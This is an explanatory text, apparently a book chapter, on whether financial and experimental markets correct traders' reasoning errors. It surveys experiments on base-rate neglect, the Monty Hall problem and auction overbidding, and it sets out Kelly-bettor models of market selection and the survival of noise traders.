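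Suppose the analyst predicts success. Out of 100 such companies, 15 succeed, and the analyst correctly predicts 12 of these successes. He also wrongly predicts success for 17 of the 85 that fail. So only 12 of his 29 predictions of success, or about 41%, are correct. The share is worth 0.41 × 500 + 0.59 × 50, or 234.5 francs. Someone who neglects the base rate takes the analyst's 80% accuracy as the chance of success, and values the share at 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 50, or 410 francs.

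In the other treatment, the company had an 85% chance of success. That gives four cases:

| Chance of success beforehand | Analyst predicts | Chance of success by Bayes' rule | Correct value (francs) | Value if you neglect the base rate (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | success | 41% | 234.5 | 410 |
| 15% | failure | 4% | 68 | 140 |
| 85% | success | 96% | 482 | 410 |
| 85% | failure | 59% | 315.5 | 140 |

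Each trader had two shares and enough cash to buy every share in the market. Before trading in each of 16 periods, they wrote down how likely they thought success was. In most periods, the median answer was the mistaken one or very close to it, so trading didn't correct the error. But a few traders came close to the right answer.

When the company had a 15% chance of success, prices were much closer to the mistaken value. When it had an 85% chance and the analyst predicted failure, prices were much closer to the correct value, even though most traders still made the mistake. In the remaining case, prices fell between the two values, which were too close together to show clearly which one prices followed.

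The difference comes from who wants to buy. With a 15% chance of success, the traders who neglect the base rate think the share is worth more than it is. A sound trader wants to sell at 300 francs, but he has only two shares, and after selling them he can't lower the price any further. With an 85% chance, the sound traders want to buy, and each has enough money to buy every share. Two of them bidding against each other could push the price up to about 315 francs even if everybody else thought the share was worth 140.

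Ganguly and his co-authors report that prices followed whichever traders valued the share most. This counts against the marginal-trader claim. The sound traders set the price in one treatment because they happened to be the optimists, and they had little effect when they were the pessimists.

Fehr and Tyran expect that short selling would have corrected the price. An unbiased trader who sold short at 400 francs would gain 165.5 francs a share on average, so he would keep selling until the price fell. That is plausible, but Ganguly and his colleagues didn't test it. A short seller would also lose 100 francs a share in the 41% of cases where the company succeeded, so a cautious one might stop well before the price was right.

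When Ganguly and his co-authors ran the same problem with balls drawn from bingo cages instead of a story about companies and analysts, the traders still neglected the base rate, though less, and prices followed the highest valuation much less closely. Prices came close to the biased value only when most of the traders were biased.

Camerer (1987), in *Do Biases in Probability Judgment Matter in Markets?*, had also used bingo cages. Suppose one cage holds one red ball and two black, another holds two red and one black, and the experimenter uses the first cage six times in ten. He draws three balls, replacing each one before the next draw, and gets one red and two black. The chance that he used the first cage is 75%, but people who judge by resemblance will be much surer than that, because the sample has the same mix of colors as the first cage. Budescu and Maciejovsky (2004), in *The Effect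 of Monetary Feedback and Information Spillovers on Cognitive Errors*, report that prices in experiments of this kind moved towards the correct value, and that the remaining errors tended to be in the direction expected from judging by resemblance.

### Two traders in six

In a game that the American television host Monty Hall made famous, a contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. Hall, who knows where the prize is, always opens an empty door from the other two and asks whether she wants to switch to the door that is still closed. She should switch, because her first choice is right one time in three, and whenever it is wrong the prize is behind the other closed door. Switching therefore wins two times in three. In many studies, 70% to 80% of people stick with their first choice, usually because they think the prize is equally likely to be behind either closed door.

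Kluger and Wyatt (2004), in *Are Judgment Errors Reflected in Market Prices and Allocations?*, turned this game into a market with six traders. An asset with the right to switch doors should have cost twice as much as one without it. Prices were wrong when all the traders in a group made the usual mistake, but close to correct when at least two reasoned correctly.

This is the best-known evidence that a few sound traders are enough. But according to Fehr and Tyran, only about a quarter of the groups had two such traders, as one would expect if about 16% of people got the problem right and the experimenters assigned them to groups of six at random. A group of 60 would almost certainly include at least two sound traders, but also about 50 confused ones, and two people can rarely outbid 50. One trader may be able to buy everything on offer in a laboratory, as in the experimental market for company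 shares, but hardly anyone can on a large exchange.

Kluger and Wyatt think that competition among the unbiased traders drives prices to the right level. In *Asset Pricing and Asymmetric Reasoning*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2012) object that the biased traders compete too. A trader who thinks the two closed doors are equally likely to win will pay too much for the asset without the right to switch, because he believes it wins half the time when it actually wins a third of the time. If several such traders bid against one another, that asset should be overpriced, so competition alone doesn't explain why it isn't.

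Economists have a standard account of how prices come to reflect facts that no single trader knows. Budescu and Maciejovsky describe an experiment by Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder in which an asset's payment depended on whether the state of the world was X, Y or Z. When it was Z, the experimenters told half the traders that it wasn't X and the other half that it wasn't Y. No trader was told that the state was Z, but prices came to match what the asset paid in that state. A trader could have worked out the state by noticing that others kept buying at prices that made no sense to him, and asking what they must know.

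Asparouhova and her co-authors point out that this account assumes people all reason correctly and differ only in their information. In the Monty Hall market, traders all have the same facts but reason differently about them, so nobody can infer a missing fact from the price.

They propose that a confused trader who sees prices far from his own answer starts to doubt his reasoning. He decides that he doesn't know the odds, rather than adopting the market's answer, and arranges his holdings so that they don't matter to him. He then no longer reacts to prices, so he no longer helps to set them, and the price depends on the traders who are still confident.

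To test this, experimenters had people trade two kinds of ticket. One paid if the last card drawn from a small deck was black, and the other paid if it was red. Halfway through trading, the experimenters drew a card, showed it and threw it away, but they never threw away the heart. That exception makes the odds hard to work out. A trader with equal numbers of both tickets doesn't need to know the odds, because he gets the same amount whichever colour comes up.

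Many traders did stop responding to prices. Prices were closer to the correct ones when more traders still responded. When the market as a whole had more of one ticket than the other, so that somebody had to bear risk, the people who ignored prices tended to hold balanced sets. The results differed a lot between student groups from different universities, and few students anywhere solved the problem. The experiment is therefore better evidence that confused traders can drop out than that they usually do so.

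The theory also needs traders who reason correctly to stay confident when prices differ from their own estimates. Asparouhova and her co-authors cite Yoram Halevy's study of people choosing between gambles with known and unknown odds. Only 4% of those who could correctly work out the odds of a two-stage lottery avoided the gambles with unknown odds, compared with 95% of those who couldn't. This fits the theory, though people who dislike unknown odds may be worse at such calculations for some other reason.

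Traders who are wrong don't always back down. Siddiqi (2009), in *Is the lure of choice reflected in market prices?*, used a four-door version of the game to study the lure of choice, which is the tendency to prefer an option because it leaves more choices open. The bias persisted with experience, and prices reflected it when at least two traders showed it strongly. In another experiment, two unbiased traders were enough to correct prices. If Asparouhova and her co-authors are right, the traders who matter most to prices are those who don't doubt themselves, whether they are right or wrong.

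### Knowing when you may be wrong

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, examined whether less biased traders know that they are less biased. The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of ignoring what you know when you guess what other people think. For example, a teacher who has known long division for 30 years may expect a child to find it obvious.

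In their experiment, 51 business students read reports from 1980 about eight real companies and predicted each company's earnings for that year. Two months later, other students traded an asset that paid the average of those predictions. The traders saw the same reports, but with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They should have ignored the actual earnings, because the first group hadn't known them.

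Suppose the first group's average prediction was $2 a share and the company really earned $3. A trader who guesses that the group predicted $2 has no bias, one who guesses $2.50 has a bias of 50%, and one who guesses $3 has a bias of 100%. After trading, the traders' guesses were about half as biased as those of other students who guessed without trading. Some of those other students learned the right answer after each guess, but this didn't help them.

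Prices also settled between the biased and unbiased values. Traders sold short in nearly half of all trades, so a lack of shares to sell can't explain why the bias remained. The reduction by half is somewhat uncertain because it was statistically reliable for only three of the eight companies, and because the traders studied at the University of Pennsylvania while the others studied at the University of Chicago.

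Afterwards the traders guessed how they ranked against one another, and their guesses were fairly accurate. They may have known less about their rank during the trading, since they guessed after seeing how it went. The less biased traders also made about 56% of the bids, offers and deals, slightly more than the 50% one would expect.

The curse of knowledge can even help a market. The owner of a car with a hidden fault could ask the price of a good one. If he wrongly assumes that buyers know about the fault, he will ask less, and the price will be closer to what the car is worth.

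In *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) studied confidence in a much larger experiment, with 2,153 people and 15 tasks that many people get wrong. One task was a version of the base-rate problem. In another, people had to forecast how savings grow, which most people underestimate. At 7% interest a year, $100 grows to about $761 in 30 years, but someone who forgets that interest earns interest will say $310.

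After each task, most participants joined a group of ten in one of three institutions. In the betting market, each person had 100 points and chose how many to stake on his own answer. The people with right answers shared all the stakes in proportion to their bets. In the auction, people bid for the right to a bonus that paid only if their answer was right, and the five highest bidders won. In the committee, each person had 100 votes and chose how many to cast for his own answer, and everybody earned more when a larger share of the votes went to the right answer. In all three, people who doubted their answers could reduce their influence.

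The price of the right answer in the betting market is the share of all the points that people staked on it:

θ = Σ xᵢbᵢ / Σ bᵢ

Here bᵢ is the number of points that person i stakes, and xᵢ is 1 if his answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose three of the ten are right and stake 80 points each, while the other seven stake 40 each. The right answer receives 240 of the 520 points, so its price is 0.46. If everybody staked the same amount, the price would be 0.30, the share of people who are right.

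The price improves because people who are right stake more than people who are wrong. General overconfidence matters much less. If all ten people stake 20 points more, the right answer attracts 300 of 720 points, and the price is still 0.42. Enke and his co-authors found that people were overconfident on average in all 15 tasks, but in the betting market those with right answers still staked more, an average of 65 points against 47.

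This is a modest improvement, since most of the points were still on wrong answers. If 29% of a group is right, as in the betting market overall, those average stakes would give the right answer a price of about 0.36.

The effect also varied widely around the average, depending on the task. The institutions helped a great deal with the growth of savings and with puzzles that require several steps of reasoning, but hardly at all with base-rate neglect. They made the winner's curse worse, because people who fell for it bet more than people who didn't. In the auction, the five winners achieved 70% of the possible improvement over the group on the multi-step puzzles and minus 15% on the winner's curse.

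In the usual version of the task, you bid for a company whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The owner knows the value, you don't, and the company is worth 50% more to you than to the owner. If you bid $60, the owner accepts only if the company is worth less than that to him. On average, you then get a company worth $30 to him and $45 to you, so you lose $15. Any positive bid loses money on average, so the right bid is zero, but a bidder who overlooks what the owner's acceptance implies will think the company is a bargain.

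Enke and his co-authors measured the correlation between confidence and accuracy in each task. It ranged from −0.13, for a task about why extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, to 0.39, for one about whether a coin that has come up heads several times is due for tails. Institutions tended to help more in tasks where this correlation was higher. Across the 15 tasks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.76 when they came from different people and over 0.9 when they came from the same people. The pattern was nearly the same in markets, auctions and committees.

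A possible reason is that people recognise their uncertainty in some tasks but not in others. Somebody estimating 30 years of compound interest in his head knows that he is unsure. Somebody who has just read that a witness is right 80% of the time may answer 80% without feeling any doubt. Enke and his co-authors found some support for this explanation in nine of the tasks, but they call it tentative. Thirty-eight researchers and students, mostly specialists in behavioural or experimental economics, tried to predict the results. They expected the institutions to help more than they did and underestimated how much the tasks would differ.

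The experiment left out almost everything else that might correct errors in a real market. People made one decision, saw no prices, and couldn't learn from the result or bet against one another's mistakes over time. The results therefore concern only self-selection.

Budescu and Maciejovsky's own experiment shows how much feedback can add. It used a logic problem that was also among the 15 tasks. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose A alone or A and 2.

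Only 17% of 96 students solved the problem on their own. They then traded the four cards in groups of eight for 16 rounds. The right cards, the A and the 7, paid dividends, the wrong ones paid nothing, and nobody could sell short. The right cards traded at higher prices, and afterwards 70% of the students solved the problem. Self-selection helped much less in the experiment by Enke and his co-authors, where the same problem ranked in the lower half of the tasks.

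Traders could in effect learn the answer from their earnings, because somebody who keeps buying 2s that pay nothing can stop without learning any logic. The students may have remembered which cards paid without understanding why. But Budescu and Maciejovsky also ran markets in which they didn't tell the traders what their cards had earned, and report that seeing other people's bids and offers helped there too.

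*Overconfidence and Market Performance*, another laboratory study, found that trading didn't systematically change how overconfident traders were. So one can't assume that trading will teach people when to stay out of a market.

### Selling to the most mistaken buyer

In the tasks above, people with wrong answers had no special reason to bet heavily. But someone who overestimates what a thing is worth will bid more for it. Malmendier and Szeidl (2020) argue in *Fishing for fools* that markets therefore give the most mistaken buyers influence out of proportion to their numbers.

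Suppose a game is worth $10 to everybody, but each buyer has a 20% chance of getting carried away and thinking it is worth $13. If the seller bargained with one buyer at random, these mistakes would add at most 60 cents to the price on average. If he instead held an auction for five bidders, the highest bidder would win and pay the second-highest bid. The price would be $13 if at least two bidders were carried away, which happens 26% of the time, so the mistakes would add 79 cents on average. With 20 bidders, each still having a 20% chance of getting carried away, at least two would be carried away 93% of the time, and the mistakes would add $2.79 on average.

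A shop with a fixed price has a harder time exploiting the same people. If it has five customers and charges $13, it makes a sale only 67% of the time and earns $8.74 on average, so it does better to charge everybody $10. The seller therefore prefers the auction, even if it costs 50 cents more to run and doesn't get the game to someone who values it more. He would also pay up to about 24 cents to attract a sixth bidder, although only he would benefit.

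Malmendier and Szeidl tested this with eBay auctions of board games that were also for sale on the site at a fixed price at the same time. Only 17% of bidders ever bid more than the fixed price, but 43% of the auctions ended above it. This is about what the argument implies, since if each bidder has a 17% chance of overbidding, an auction with eight bidders has a 41% chance of including at least two who do. Their model implies that an overbidder won about 73% of the auctions.

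Jones studied eBay auctions of Amazon gift cards, which have their value printed on them. In 41% of the auctions, the winning bid was higher than that value. In another study, 83 flats were sold at a single auction and 31 of the sales fell through. Within a few weeks, the sellers found new buyers by ordinary negotiation, at prices on average 13% lower than at the auction. Roman lawyers were already debating whether a bid made in "bidder's heat" was binding.

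Some eBay bidders may have missed the cheaper listing without misjudging what the game was worth. Malmendier and Szeidl count this inattention as a bias too. The distinction doesn't affect the price, because the seller gets the same money whether the bidder didn't look or got carried away.

These auctions have one seller, one item, and no way to sell short, which is about as bad for the marginal-trader claim as a market can be. With 50 copies of a game for 100 people, the 17 who overestimate it still get one each, but the other 83 set the price. Sellers of collectibles and houses don't have that many identical items to sell. Malmendier and Szeidl report, as their theory would predict, that auctions are more common for unique things than for standard ones, and that house sellers try especially hard to attract more bidders where buyers are prone to overbid.

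### Betting on elections

The Iowa Electronic Markets are a long-running test outside the laboratory, in which people bet their own money on elections. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999) review the evidence from them in *Wishes, expectations and actions*. In the markets they discuss, a contract on a candidate pays $1 times the candidate's share of the vote, so if she gets 43% it pays 43 cents. A price of 45 cents is therefore a forecast of 45%, which anyone can compare with the result after the election.

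As one would expect, the traders were too optimistic about the party they preferred, read the news in its favour, and bought more of its contracts. They also made plain mistakes. Traders could buy a bundle of one contract on every candidate for $1. If the separate contracts were selling for $1.05 in total, anyone could buy a bundle, sell the pieces and make 5 cents without risk. In the 1992 market, traders often left such gains for others to take.

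The prices were still very accurate. Across 106 contracts in 20 markets, the final price missed the result by an average of 2.39 percentage points. In the four largest North American markets, the average error was 1.75 points, and the markets often did much better than the last opinion polls. Errors were smaller in markets with more money and fewer candidates.

Forsythe and his co-authors suggest that relatively few influential marginal traders kept the prices accurate, but say they have no direct test of this. *The quandary*, a lecture slide about the same markets, says that the marginal traders and those who posted standing offers seemed more rational than the rest. It also says that unbalanced wishful thinking affects prices in the laboratory.

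That points to another explanation, which doesn't require any especially rational traders. In an election, supporters of each side make the same mistake in opposite directions. If traders with half the money expect Smith to do three points better than she will, and those with the other half expect her to do three points worse, the price can be right even though every trader is wrong. In the laboratory markets for company shares, the errors all went in the same direction, so they couldn't cancel. The Iowa record is therefore weaker support for the marginal-trader claim than it first seems, because we would expect the same record with or without unbiased traders at the margin.

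The Iowa prices also showed no long-shot bias, the tendency for unlikely outcomes to cost more than they are worth. There was good reason to expect one, because betting on an unlikely outcome takes much less money than betting against it. Suppose a contract costs 10 cents and two traders have $10 each. The trader who thinks it is underpriced can buy 100 contracts. The trader who thinks it is overpriced has to buy $1 bundles, each including one of the contracts, to have any to sell. She buys ten bundles, sells the ten contracts for $1 in total, and uses that dollar to buy one more bundle and sell one more contract. She can sell only 11 contracts while the optimist can buy 100, so the optimist has about nine times as much influence on the price.

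Some prediction markets may still price long shots badly. An Iowa vote-share contract on a candidate with 5% support is fairly safe, because it will pay close to 5 cents. A contract that pays $1 if she wins and nothing otherwise is a gamble with a small chance of a large prize. In the preference-reversal experiments, people overpriced that kind of bet. The large commercial prediction markets mostly sell this second kind of contract. The seller of a 10-cent contract usually has to put up the other 90 cents, so the optimist has the same advantage as in Iowa.

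Their accuracy is also harder to check. If a contract costs 30 cents and the event happens, the price may still have been right, because events with a 30% chance often happen. One has to look at many contracts that cost about 30 cents and see whether about 30% of them paid out. Forecasters call a market that passes this test well calibrated. If there were a long-shot bias, 5-cent contracts might pay out only 3% of the time. Buyers would then lose 40% of their money on average, while a seller who put up 95 cents each time would earn only about 2%, and might have to wait months to be paid. A few unbiased traders could know that the price was too high and still have better uses for their money.

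## Whether irrational traders lose their influence

A buyer who keeps overpaying for contracts on long shots gradually loses money to the sellers, even if she never works out why. As she has less to bet, the price should come to depend less on her opinion and more on theirs.

Economists call this process market selection. Plott expected trading to change how people choose, but market selection requires only that trading change how much money each of them has.

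### The road with the petrol stations

The American economist Armen Alchian made the argument about firms in 1950. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road that was could predict where the travellers would be a day later, even though none of them had planned a route. Firms likewise survive if they make money, whatever their reasons for acting as they do. The Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) opens with the passage in which Alchian wrote that "those who suffer losses disappear".

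Alchian argued that firms need only make a profit to survive, not the largest possible one. In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that natural selection among firms justifies assuming that they maximise profits. He also argued that speculators who make prices less stable must, on average, buy when prices are high and sell when they are low, so they lose money and have to leave the market.

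In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) trace how others extended the argument to investors. Paul Cootner wrote in 1964 that people who forecast share prices better than average would grow richer, so their forecasts would have more influence on the price and move it closer to the true value.

Blume and Easley also describe objections, including one from Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, who showed that a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will almost certainly fail eventually, because it pays out money it would need to survive a long enough run of bad years. Some firms that follow other rules survive. If Dutta and Radner are right, most of the firms that remain after a long time did not maximise profits.

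### Two bettors and a coin

The argument is simplest for a prediction market whose traders all follow a rule that John Kelly published in 1956. A Kelly bettor divides his money between the possible outcomes in proportion to how likely he thinks they are. If his beliefs are right, no other rule makes his money grow faster in the long run.

Suppose two people bet repeatedly on a coin that may be biased. A heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and a tails ticket pays $1 if it lands tails. The optimist is sure the chance of heads is 80%, and the pessimist is sure it is 40%. Each starts with $100.

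Together they spend $120 of their $200 on heads, so a heads ticket costs 60 cents and a tails ticket 40 cents. At those prices the market takes in exactly what it pays out.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Spends on heads tickets | $80 | $40 |
| Spends on tails tickets | $20 | $60 |
| Has after heads | $133.33 | $66.67 |
| Has after tails | $50 | $150 |

If the coin lands heads, the optimist owns two-thirds of the money. He still puts the chance of heads at 80% and the pessimist still puts it at 40%, but the price for the next toss is ⅔ × 80 + ⅓ × 40, or 66.7 cents.

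Suppose one person thinks the coin is equally likely to have an 80% or a 40% chance of heads, and she sees one head. By Bayes' rule, the probability she gives to the 80% coin rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two-thirds, so she now puts the chance of another head at 66.7%. The price has moved exactly as her opinion did, although neither bettor has changed his mind.

This is true in general. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that the price in such a market is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth:

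p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here wᵢ is bettor i's share of all the money and pᵢ is the probability he gives to the event. After each result, shares of wealth change the way degrees of belief do under Bayes' rule. Each bettor's share is multiplied by the probability he gave to what happened, divided by the probability implied by the price.

In the example, each head doubles the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the pessimist's, and each tail divides that ratio by three. After ten tosses with eight heads, the optimist has about 28 times as much as the pessimist, and a heads ticket costs nearly 79 cents.

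Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors betting on a fair coin, whose estimates of the chance of heads were spread at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the proportion of heads so far. After 15 rounds, ten of which had come up heads, the richest bettors were those who put the chance of heads at about two-thirds.

They also prove a guarantee that holds for any series of events, even one chosen by an adversary to make the market predict badly. The market's score is the product of the probabilities its prices gave to the events that happened, and a bettor's score is the same product for his own probabilities. The market's score is always at least the best bettor's score times the share of the money he started with. With two bettors who start with equal money, it is at least half the best bettor's score. This follows because a bettor's final share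 of the money is his starting share times his score divided by the market's, and nobody can end up with more than all the money.

### What the example leaves out

The two bettors never notice that the price contains information, never add savings or withdraw winnings, and pay no fees. They also see the result at once and can bet again. Selection is much slower when the errors are smaller or the events are rarer. If the chance of heads is 80%, someone who believes it is 75% will typically need about 100 tosses to fall to half the wealth of someone who believes the correct figure. If they bet on presidential elections instead, that would take about 400 years.

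Blume and Easley doubt that selection explains much about markets like the Iowa election markets. In *The Market Organism* (2006), they suggest that the accuracy of those markets may be due at least as much to traders who learn from prices.

The bettors must also stake the right amounts. Suppose that a ticket paying $1 on heads always costs 60 cents and the chance of heads is 80%. Under the Kelly rule, a bettor risks half his money on each toss. Over ten tosses with eight heads, this turns $100 into about $250. A bettor who risks 85% each time ends with about $82, and one who risks everything is broke after the first tail, though all three have the same correct belief. So a bettor with correct beliefs who stakes too much can lose his money to a more careful bettor whose beliefs are wrong, and Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that the price may then become less accurate.

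Many gamblers stake less than the Kelly rule recommends, to be safe. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount is the same as using the full rule with a belief between your own and the market price. If both our bettors stake half the Kelly amount, the first head raises the price only to 63.3 cents.

Selection can't produce a belief that nobody holds. In Blume and Easley's basic example, the price ends up at the belief of whoever is closest to the truth, so it is still wrong if that person is wrong. The price can even become less accurate. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is really 60%. The first price, 60 cents, is exactly right because the two traders' errors cancel. But the optimist's error costs slightly more than the pessimist's, because he loses so much on tails. If 100 tosses produce 60 heads, the pessimist owns over 90% of the money and the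 price is about 43 cents. A few more heads would give nearly everything to the optimist and raise the price to almost 80 cents.

In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, Massari objects that the standard models of selection favour the single most accurate trader, and so lose the benefit of averaging people with opposite biases. Massari gets a better result by assuming that some people let the market consensus influence their beliefs.

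The two bettors show how that could work if each stakes only a tenth of the Kelly amount, and so behaves as if he mostly believed the market price. When the price falls below 60 cents, the optimist has the better bets and wins some money back, and when it rises above 60, the pessimist does. Both stay in the market, and the price usually remains within about 10 cents of the truth. Their caution makes the price more accurate here, but if one of them were right, it would slow the price's move toward the truth.

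### Getting rich by mistake

Kelly bettors want their money to grow as fast as possible. Most people also want to limit their risk, and it isn't irrational to give up some growth to do so.

Suppose that each year shares are equally likely to gain 20% or lose 10%, while cash earns nothing. A sensible but cautious investor keeps 60% of her money in shares. An overconfident one, who underestimates how much shares vary, keeps all his money in them. After 40 years, half of them good and half bad, her $1,000 has become about $2,800 and his about $4,660. His mistake has made him richer than her and given him more influence over prices.

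*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models "noise traders", people who trade on mistaken beliefs. In the model, noise traders who misjudge the variance of returns can earn higher average returns than rational investors who dislike risk just as much, and they can come to own most of the wealth.

Blume and Easley have two objections. First, the model assumes that the noise traders don't affect prices. If they owned most of the market, their enthusiasm would raise share prices, which would reduce their returns and might give the rational investors a chance to profit.

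The second objection is to the claim that noise traders can flourish as a group even if each of them is likely to fail. Suppose 1,000 people each start with $1 and repeatedly bet everything on separate coin flips, with a 60% chance of doubling their money and a 40% chance of losing it all. After ten rounds, about six people still have money, with $1,024 each, so the group has about six times what it started with. But after 20 rounds there is a 96% chance that everyone is broke. The group's wealth keeps growing only if the group has infinitely many members. Blume and Easley say that De Long and his co-authors made this kind of error by letting the number of traders go to infinity before they let time pass.

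Optimism can still increase a trader's share of wealth when the model includes traders' effect on prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) studies a market with one rational and one mistaken trader, who spend their money only at the end. If both are as willing to take risks as a Kelly bettor, the mistaken trader's share of wealth always shrinks toward zero. If both are more cautious than that, the same happens to pessimists and wild optimists, but a moderate optimist ends up with nearly all the wealth. His optimism partly offsets his caution and brings his portfolio closer to the one that grows fastest.

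### When the truth wins

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, give conditions under which selection does favour correct beliefs. The most important is that markets are complete, which means that people can bet for or against anything that might happen. In their later survey, they also assume that the total amount of goods stays within fixed limits. Attitudes to risk then don't matter in the long run. Only two things do, how accurate people's beliefs are and how patient they are. For repeated independent events like the coin tosses, they combine the two in a survival index:

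sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σ ρₛ log(ρₛ / ρᵢₛ)

Here βᵢ measures trader i's patience, ρₛ is the true probability of outcome s, and ρᵢₛ is the probability the trader assigns to it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they become less accurate. Any trader with a lower index than another eventually has almost nothing.

If everybody is equally patient, a trader with correct beliefs therefore drives out the rest. But suppose the chance of heads is 80%. One trader knows this and spends 5% of her wealth each round, while another thinks it is 70% and spends 2%. Relative to her, he loses about 2.5% a round from his mistake but gains about 3% from spending less. He eventually owns almost all the wealth, and heads tickets cost 70 cents.

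If several traders with different beliefs tie for the highest index, the price never settles. It keeps moving from near one trader's belief to near another's, and it may rarely be close to the truth.

Being able to learn is not enough to keep a trader in the market either. Blume and Easley compare traders who all update their beliefs correctly and will all find the truth eventually. Those who consider more complicated theories have more to estimate, so they learn more slowly, and the others drive them out of the market. An open-minded trader can lose her money to someone who began with a narrower set of ideas that happened to include the right one.

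Complete markets are a demanding condition, because many things are hard or impossible to bet against, as people who wanted to sell Palm shares short found. Blume and Easley construct an example in which this reverses the result. Two people save by buying the same asset, which doubles their money each period. She knows this, but he thinks it triples their money, so he saves more. They start with equal wealth, but she has about 16% of their combined wealth after four periods and less than 2% after ten. She would win if she could bet with him about the return, but the only asset for sale is the one he overrates. Coury finds more generally that incomplete markets allow a range of beliefs to survive, some of which never approach the truth.

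This doesn't mean that governments should try to make markets complete. When prices improve because mistaken people become poor, the benefit goes to everyone else. Two people with different beliefs can both be happy to make a bet that will eventually ruin one of them. In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) propose a way to judge the welfare of people who disagree, and argue that restrictions on trading can sometimes make them better off.

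### A little money in the right place

A trader who has lost nearly everything may still affect prices. Kogan and his co-authors give an extreme example in which a company will pay a single dividend next year, anywhere from $1 a share to almost nothing. One trader spends his small fortune on claims that pay mainly if the dividend collapses. If it does, he receives almost everything the company pays out.

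Such a disaster leaves so little to share that his purchases take most of it, and the other investors could be left destitute. To avoid this, they will pay much more for a safe bond than before and much less for the share. By the formulas in this model, a trader with only about 0.3% of all wealth halves the price of the share relative to the bond.

This trader wants those claims for whatever reason. Kogan and colleagues also examine a more ordinary trader, who is too pessimistic about economic growth. In one calculation, his share of the wealth falls from a half to 1% by the middle of the period, yet he still has a large effect on the price of anything that pays out in a severe slump. In another, the rational trader almost certainly has nearly all the wealth, but the extra return investors get for a given amount of risk is still about three times what it would be if the pessimist had never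 existed.

The effect seems less general than this suggests. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) lets people spend money as they go along and uses a stricter test for an effect on prices. Worse forecasters then lose both their wealth and their influence, provided either that the economy can't grow without limit or that people's dislike of risking a given proportion of their spending can't increase without limit. If neither condition holds, a bad forecaster can keep a substantial share of the economy, or lose it and still move prices.

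### Customers don't go bankrupt

All these models concern people who bet their wealth against one another. Most people usually take part in markets as shoppers and employees, and Fehr and Tyran ask why someone with intransitive preferences should ever have to leave those markets.

Suppose a woman earns $3,000 a month and wastes 5% of it on famous brands of aspirin and other goods that are no better than the cheap versions. Because she earns another $3,000 every month, she has as much influence on the price of aspirin after 60 months as she had at the start. An investor who loses 5% of his wealth every month and has no other income has less than 5% of it left after 60 months.

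Mr. S., whose preferences among three jobs are circular, is even safer. His employer pays him to teach, whether or not his preferences are consistent, so he would still have his salary even if somebody exploited them to take $300 a year from him.

This limits the selection argument more than the technical conditions do. The mug owners who show the endowment effect and the bidders who overpay on eBay use money they earned elsewhere. Selection can still work on the firms that sell to them, but a firm survives by selling what customers will pay for, and customers may pay $13 at auction for a game worth $10.

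### Tests

Kendall and Oprea (2018), in *Are biased beliefs fit to survive?*, tested in a laboratory whether people with mistaken beliefs also save in a way that would let them survive. Participants divided some wealth between spending and two securities whose values depended on a difficult reasoning problem related to the Monty Hall game. If those who got the problem wrong had been the most eager to invest, like the optimist who thought his money would triple, they could have driven out the others.

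The opposite happened. In the main version of the experiment, most people had badly biased beliefs and spent too much. The minority with unbiased beliefs spent close to the best possible amount, so they would have come out ahead on both beliefs and spending. Kendall and Oprea see this as strong support for selection. It is good evidence that irrational traders needn't commonly survive in practice, even though it is easy to build models in which they do. But people who can solve a hard puzzle may also be better at planning their spending in an experiment, and it is less clear that good forecasters of share prices are thriftier than bad ones.

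Most experimental markets leave selection out. Gladyrev, Powell and Shestakova (2014) point out in *The Effect of Financial Selection in Experimental Asset Markets* that traders who have survived in a market may behave differently from randomly chosen participants. Students in a bubble experiment are usually there because they answered an advertisement, so they may be a poor guide to how investors who have lasted ten years behave.

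Outside the laboratory, losing money doesn't seem to stop people from trading. Daniel and Hirshleifer (2016), in *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading*, review evidence that individuals and professional managers trade aggressively even when this brings high risk and low returns after costs. They attribute this to overconfidence, which would also make losing traders slow to conclude that they should stop.

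Some irrational traders stop trading, as some private investors did in the study by Seru, Shumway and Stoffman. But a dentist who earns $150,000 a year and loses $5,000 on shares can afford to keep trading until he retires. If he stops, a new investor may take his place.

The models of Kelly bettors assume that nobody brings in new money, but new money can preserve the influence of mistaken traders. Suppose that these traders lose 10% of their money to better ones every year, and that beginners with the same mistaken beliefs bring in $10 million a year from their salaries. The mistaken traders' total will settle at $100 million, where their annual losses equal the new money. Each mistaken trader gradually loses money, but the group has as much influence on prices after 50 years as after 30. If they lost only 5% a year, perhaps because trading had become cheaper, their total would settle at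 $200 million, and they would have more influence.

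## Votes, juries and science: whether a group can be rational

A market's prices can stay wrong for 50 years if beginners keep bringing in new money. One can find this out by comparing the prices with the facts, without treating the market as a person. In 1954 James Buchanan objected to economists who went further and asked whether a society's choices were rational. *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Denis, 2017) quotes his main reason, that the question "implies the imputation to that group of an organic existence". Buchanan thought that only people have goals, so only people can pursue them well or badly.

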